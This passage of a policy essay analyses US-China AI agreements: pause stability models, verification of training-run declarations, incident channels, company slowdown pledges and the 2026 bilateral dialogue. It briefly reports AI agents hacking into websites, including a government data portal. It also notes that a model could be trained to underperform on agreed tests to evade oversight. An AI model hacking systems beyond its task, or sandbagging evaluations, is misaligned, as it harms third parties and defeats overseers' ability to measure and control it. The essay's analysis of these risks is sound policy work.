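Gan's result resembles an older explanation of why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Gan cites, Robert Powell argued that a large and rapid shift in power can make a settlement impossible. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight before it loses power.

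Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing income worth 100, of which 10 arrives this year and 90 later. A war destroys a fifth of whatever is left, and the winner takes the rest. A would win a war today with 70 percent probability, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to it. By next year its chance of winning will fall to 20 percent, and it could then extract only 0.2 × 72 = 14.4. Even if B hands over all of this year's income, A gets only 24.4 by waiting, so it fights. A fair split would leave both better off than a war, but B can't commit itself to honoring the split.

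In a pause, the leader faces a similar choice as its response window shrinks. It may restart before the window closes, even if the follower has always complied. Gan points out that, unlike in Powell's account, the visible gap between the countries stays the same. What each country could do if it cheated changes, so a government watching only its rival's models would miss the shift.

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain that is meant to survive such shifts. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and the leader, instead of paying it, goes on sharing other discoveries as it makes them. The bargain is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for promising not to build weapons.

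Paying the laggard to stop racing doesn't work. The leader would stop paying instalments once it was safely ahead, and the laggard could take a single payment and keep racing. Sharing research also saves the laggard from duplicating work and repeating the leader's mistakes.

Whether this works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When early advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the gap is large enough. When early advances are valuable and the prize for coming first is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. The gap can also be too small, presumably because a laggard that is nearly level has too good a chance of winning to give up the race.

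The nuclear precedent is encouraging but hard to interpret. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have, and think civilian nuclear help was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. They add that alliances with nuclear powers kept others from building a bomb, and that critics believe the civilian help spread weapons technology.

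For AI, their bargain conflicts with Gan's. Sharing knowledge preserves the laggard's threat, but it may also shorten the time the leader has to respond to cheating. Halving diffusion in Gan's model raises the first-day catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and sharing frontier research would shorten it. The leader would have to share discoveries that are valuable but don't help much with the banned research, such as medical applications, and these are hard to separate from the rest when AI is general-purpose.

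### Terms that change with the calendar

A fixed standard for detecting violations becomes inadequate as the time needed to catch up shrinks. Finding a secret programme after ten months is soon enough when catching up takes 12 months, but too late a year into the pause, when it takes 8.61 months. In the main example, the detection rate needed to deter cheating doubles over two years. Negotiators could write the tighter standards into the agreement from the start, when both sides have the most to gain from signing.

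Review dates would let governments check whether inspectors are meeting the standard before extending the pause. A review should also count each side's compute. If compute has grown, each country may have much less time to respond to a violation than it did at the last review, even if neither has changed its models.

A scheduled restart protects the leader even if inspectors miss a secret programme. In Gan's main example, a follower can't overtake the leader during a pause of less than 12 months. Several short pauses in a row are less safe than the length of each one suggests, because a secret programme that goes unnoticed in the first pause keeps its progress in the second. Each renewal therefore has to depend on a thorough search for hidden work.

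Governments could also slow the decline in a pause's stability by limiting compute growth. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred a version of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of compute instead of building many more data centres, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. The two countries would give up much of the economic growth that Plan A is supposed to bring. The limit would also have to bind both of them, because a government that stopped building while its rival continued would have less time to respond.

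Another option is to keep moving slowly. In Gan's main example, a leader that spends 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed, stays ahead of a follower that races. But its lead shrinks almost to nothing, so it would have hardly any time to respond if the follower sped up. If it spends 5 percent, it always has at least 4.5 months to respond.

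## Which AI commitments would be cheap to monitor and quick to reverse?

A pause needs monitoring that gets stricter over time, and no two governments have agreed to try one. The United States and China have discussed much smaller commitments, such as a promise to warn each other about serious AI accidents. The table scores six of these smaller commitments and a pause, assuming the two countries are the only parties. The last column counts only the gains a violator would keep after the other side responds.

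| Commitment | Monitoring cost | Detection delay | Reversal time | Lasting gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Very low | Days if the damage is visible, otherwise perhaps never | None | Small |
| Advance declaration of large training runs | Moderate | Weeks to months | Almost none | Small to moderate |
| Shared safety tests | Low | Months, or never | None, but neither side can take back what it has shared | Small |
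| Waiting period before release of a much stronger model | Low for public release, high for secret use | Hours for public release, months for secret use | Days | Moderate |
| Matched safety research | Moderate | Months | Weeks | Small |
| Human control of nuclear use | Very high | Perhaps never | Days to months | Small in peacetime, unclear in a crisis |
| Halt | High | Months | Weeks to months | Possibly decisive |

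All of these scores are judgements, because nobody has measured them. The most certain is the detection delay for a public release, because anybody can see the release. The least certain is the lasting gain from breaking a halt, which depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be.

### Reasons for the scores

An incident channel needs little more than a secure line and trained staff at each end. A government would break its promise by hiding an incident or lying about it, but some incidents come out anyway because they harm somebody else. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince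 the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government trying to explain an accident wants its rival to believe it, so it has a reason to use the channel honestly. But a government caught in a deliberate intrusion could use the same channel to call it an accident. A warning would be more convincing with records that the other side could check.

A government that agreed to share safety tests could cheat by keeping its best methods to itself. Its rival might never notice, but the cheater would gain little. Sharing too much is a bigger risk. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, warns that in some areas, testing for a dangerous ability is close to working out how to build it. He would still want an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. A government can stop sharing at any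 time, but its rival will keep what it has already learned.

A waiting period gives defenders time to repair software and prepare before a much stronger model becomes widely available. Anthropic tried something similar by itself in 2026. In April it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their systems, and the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). In June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards.

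A delayed release is easy to monitor because rivals can see when a model goes on sale, and quick to reverse because a company with a model ready can release it within days. But the project included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The Chinese government might see a delay on these terms as two months in which American organisations repair their systems while American intelligence agencies exploit the flaws in Chinese ones. A reciprocal version would probably have to include some warning about the flaws.

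Matched safety research, which made the pause last longer in Gan's model, is only moderately hard to monitor. Inspectors can count the chips and staff assigned to it, but would find it harder to judge the quality of the research. A cheater could use the same resources to build more capable models, but its own systems would be less safe. Moving staff back to capability work would take weeks. Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

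A commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear use is almost impossible to verify. Each government would have to let its rival examine its nuclear command system, which is among its best-kept secrets, and could change the software after the inspectors left. President Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless affirmed the principle in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its policy depend on the other's. Each thought the restraint was a good idea anyway, so the commitment can hold without monitoring, but it is not conditional. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might change its mind. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated command system, Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate after such an attack.

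A halt would be hard to monitor because inspectors would have to search for hidden chips and secret research, as MIRI's draft agreement shows. A country could resume training within weeks if the terms let it keep its data centres running for other work, but it would need far longer if they required it to dismantle them.

### Declared training runs, from violation to response

Daley's declaration agreement would require laboratories and cloud providers, under national law, to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation.

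Suppose the agreement requires states to declare any run above 10²⁶ operations. One state secretly starts a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 50,000 H100 chips that its records list as serving customers. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 174 days. The inspection dates are invented.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The undeclared run starts |
| 30 | The first monthly record does not fit the site's network traffic |
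| 45 | The technical body asks for an explanation |
| 58 | The run passes the threshold |
| 60 | Inspectors enter the site under a rapid challenge procedure |
| 75 | The technical body reports a violation, and the other state stops declaring its own runs |
| 174 | The run would finish |

The detection delay is 75 days and the reversal time is zero, so the response comes 99 days before the model is ready. If the technical body audited each site only once a year, it would find the violation about six months after the run finished.

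However, the violator may not mind much if its rival stops declaring runs. Suppose mutual declaration is worth 3, secret training is worth 3.5 until the other side responds, and racing without declarations is worth 2.8. At ρ = 1, the formula then gives a maximum response lag of four months, half the limit with the standard payoffs, even though the temptation to cheat is a quarter as large. A low-stakes commitment can therefore be less stable than a more valuable one.

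Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of reciprocal market access. If such penalties lowered the payoff after a violation from 2.8 to 2, the limit would rise to about 13 months. Even an annual audit would then be barely frequent enough to deter cheating, though it would come too late to give any warning. But a trade dispute could weaken the penalty, because a government that has already lost access to its rival's market has less to lose by cheating.

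### When capability grows without a large run

A state could comply with this agreement and still surprise its rival. Daley notes that developers can give a model new abilities without retraining it, by letting it use more computation when it answers a question. They can also train more efficiently. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, after two years a run just below the threshold produces a model that would have needed eight times the computation when the parties signed. A state might also divide a large run among several companies or countries so that no single part reaches the threshold.

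Splitting a run would probably break the rules, but the other two methods would not, so inspectors could do their job perfectly and find no violation. The parties could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor more ordinary commercial work, which would expose more secrets. They could instead require a declaration whenever a model scores far above its predecessors on agreed tests, however its developer achieved the improvement. That would cover all three methods, but a developer could avoid running the tests or train the model to do badly on them.

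Daley accepts that computation is only a temporary guide to capability. It remains useful while the biggest advances need large, visible training runs. Once advances no longer need such runs, a state that relies on declarations may be less prepared for a surprise than one that never had them.

### Do the easiest commitments reduce the danger?

The main objection to commitments that are easy to monitor and quick to reverse is that they don't slow the AI race. A government can report its accidents, declare its training runs and still build superintelligence as fast as it can. If the main danger is a system that its developers can't control, warning the rival a month before training it may make no difference. These commitments may be easy because they require so little, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties in general.

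It can make sense to try a commitment that will probably fail, instead of one more likely to last, if it would reduce the danger much more. Suppose an incident channel has a 90 percent chance of lasting and would lower the risk of a catastrophe by half a percentage point if it did, for an expected benefit of 0.45 points. Suppose a halt would lower the risk by eight points if it lasted and raise it by one if it collapsed. With these invented figures, the halt has the higher expected benefit if its chance of lasting is above about 16 percent.

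Supporters of small commitments reply that governments need practice. A state that has checked declarations for several years has instruments, trained inspectors and officials who know one another, and it could use them in a larger agreement.

The best historical support for this reply comes from agreements on military exercises in Europe. A large exercise resembles a large training run in that a rival may mistake it for preparation for something worse. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. The promise was voluntary and gave nobody a right to inspect. By 1986, negotiators at Stockholm could build on a decade of experience with announcements. The Stockholm Document lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice to 42 days and introduced inspections that the host could not refuse. The INF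 Treaty followed in 1987 with far more intrusive inspections.

But the Stockholm inspections required more than habit, because Gorbachev's government also had to overrule its generals. The arms race continued despite the 1963 hotline, and the Soviet Union went from about a hundred long-range land-based missiles that year to about 1,500 in 1972.

The American and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They met again in Shanghai in November 2026 and reviewed how both had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The talks may well have prevented collisions, but they have not led to limits on either side's weapons. China cancelled them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

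The record therefore supports a fairly weak version of the reply. Small commitments give governments tools they can use once they want a larger agreement, but there is little evidence that the commitments make them want one. Timing is also a problem, because twelve years passed between Helsinki and the INF Treaty, longer than many people in the field expect to have before superintelligence.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

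Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The two governments held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

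ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses AI. Neither passage limits what a country may build. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, said the channel's value depended on whether the text defined an incident and on who would answer at each end.

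Trump ruled out a slowdown almost immediately, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the country led by at least a year and said a leading country shouldn't open its work to its rival. Daley had foreseen this objection to declarations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence also made him more willing to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both effects are plausible, since the leading country can hold talks without giving up its lead.

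Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heads the American side, said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him saying that they were still setting up the incident channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that ten days later he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

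China's official statements favour talks and human control of AI but do not offer a slowdown. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

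DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that prominent Chinese specialists have openly rejected a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development mattered more than anything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Their remarks are not government policy, but mandatory reports inside China would make an incident channel more useful because Beijing would learn of more incidents that it could pass on.

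According to Bessent, the presidents agreed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major operations. The difference matters because an army might use AI to choose many small targets without launching what it would call a major operation.

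The second part was the dialogue between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported beforehand that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject be what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned or what came of it.

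The dispute over chips also threatens the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Sheehan wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. That will be difficult while the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, where officials are used to exchanging concessions.

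### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own systems safer whatever the other country does, because it considers this essential to its own security. Officials and researchers would meet to share warnings, methods for testing models and experience with regulation. Binding agreements would be welcome, but the proposal doesn't depend on them.

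Sheehan doesn't expect the two sides to trust each other. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take some risk very seriously, but Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation soon shows whether the other side has put real thought and work into the problem. Without such information, each government would probably assume the other was ignoring safety to win. The right people have to attend, however. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion therefore drifted into politics and trade.

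MacCarthy and Schonander also support parallel measures and reject bargaining, in which one side adopts a safety measure only because the other does. They disagree with Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese development and modestly constrain American capabilities.

Parallel safety needs no threat of retaliation, no inspectors and no agreed definition of a violation. But each government will take only the measures that benefit it enough at home. Suppose a safeguard costs a country 3 and prevents harm worth 2 at home and 2 abroad. A country that adopts it alone loses 1, so neither country does. If both adopted it, each would gain 1, because each would also benefit from the other's safeguard. But each would gain 2 if only the other adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional commitment could help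 the countries where parallel action can't.

Slowing down is probably a measure of this kind, since the country that slows bears most of the burden and the whole world shares the benefit. Testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft are probably worthwhile for each country anyway. The parallel approach therefore suits testing and security much better than restraint. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

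### When one defector can end restraint by all

The race also involves several companies within each country, which makes reciprocal restraint harder. Suppose each company promises to hold back as long as all the others do, and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep their promises for a year is 90 percent with two companies, 74 percent with six and 60 percent with ten.

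Averages also hide the member most tempted to cheat. For example, five companies might keep the agreement if cheating would be answered within eight months, while the sixth would keep it only if the answer came within two. If the others need three months to discover cheating, the sixth will cheat. If the other five then resume at full speed, they harm one another as well as the cheater. Punishing only the cheater would be better, but competitors that jointly refuse to deal with another company may break competition law.

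A company can also make its promise depend on its position in the race. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised this pledge so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This protects Anthropic from stopping alone while a less careful company overtakes it. But if every company adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause. The condition also gives competitors no reason to hold back, because it depends on how far behind they are, not on whether they restrain themselves.

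In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Hosting evaluators doesn't slow a company much, so the pledge is fairly easy to keep. It could also make larger promises possible, because evaluators could see a secret training run while it was happening, though rivals would benefit only if the evaluators could tell them about it.

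On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require a company to respond if another breaks its word. Its advantage is that it includes most of the leading American developers, but they promised better controls rather than restraint. It is unclear how far they have carried it out.

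Anthropic has since taken some measures by itself. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the main and most expensive stage of training, of its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). It has also paused releases of new frontier models. UA.News adds that smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay.

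Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports another new rule. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it may not use that model for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. The delay is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Outsiders can't see whether the company follows the rule, but embedded evaluators could.

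Competitors have not matched the delay. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed future flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, but no immediate delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic has given up a large part of any lead it had without asking for anything in return. Osgood would have approved, but he would have wanted the other companies to respond before Anthropic took another step.

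Amodei thinks voluntary measures won't secure widespread compliance and wants Congress to make them law. One proposed rule would bar every developer, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to build its successor. A law would give the companies the outside enforcer that rival states lack. A large enough fine could make cheating unprofitable for every company, even the most impatient. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI company Argil, objected that Amodei had said nothing about who would control the regulator, and that established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

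An American law would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei says are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. Two waiting periods a year would total four to six months, enough to erase a six-month lead within about a year if research stopped completely during each one. The loss would be smaller in practice, because people and older models could continue the work. China could remove the problem by adopting the same rule, but each government would then need a way to monitor how the other country's companies used their unreleased models.
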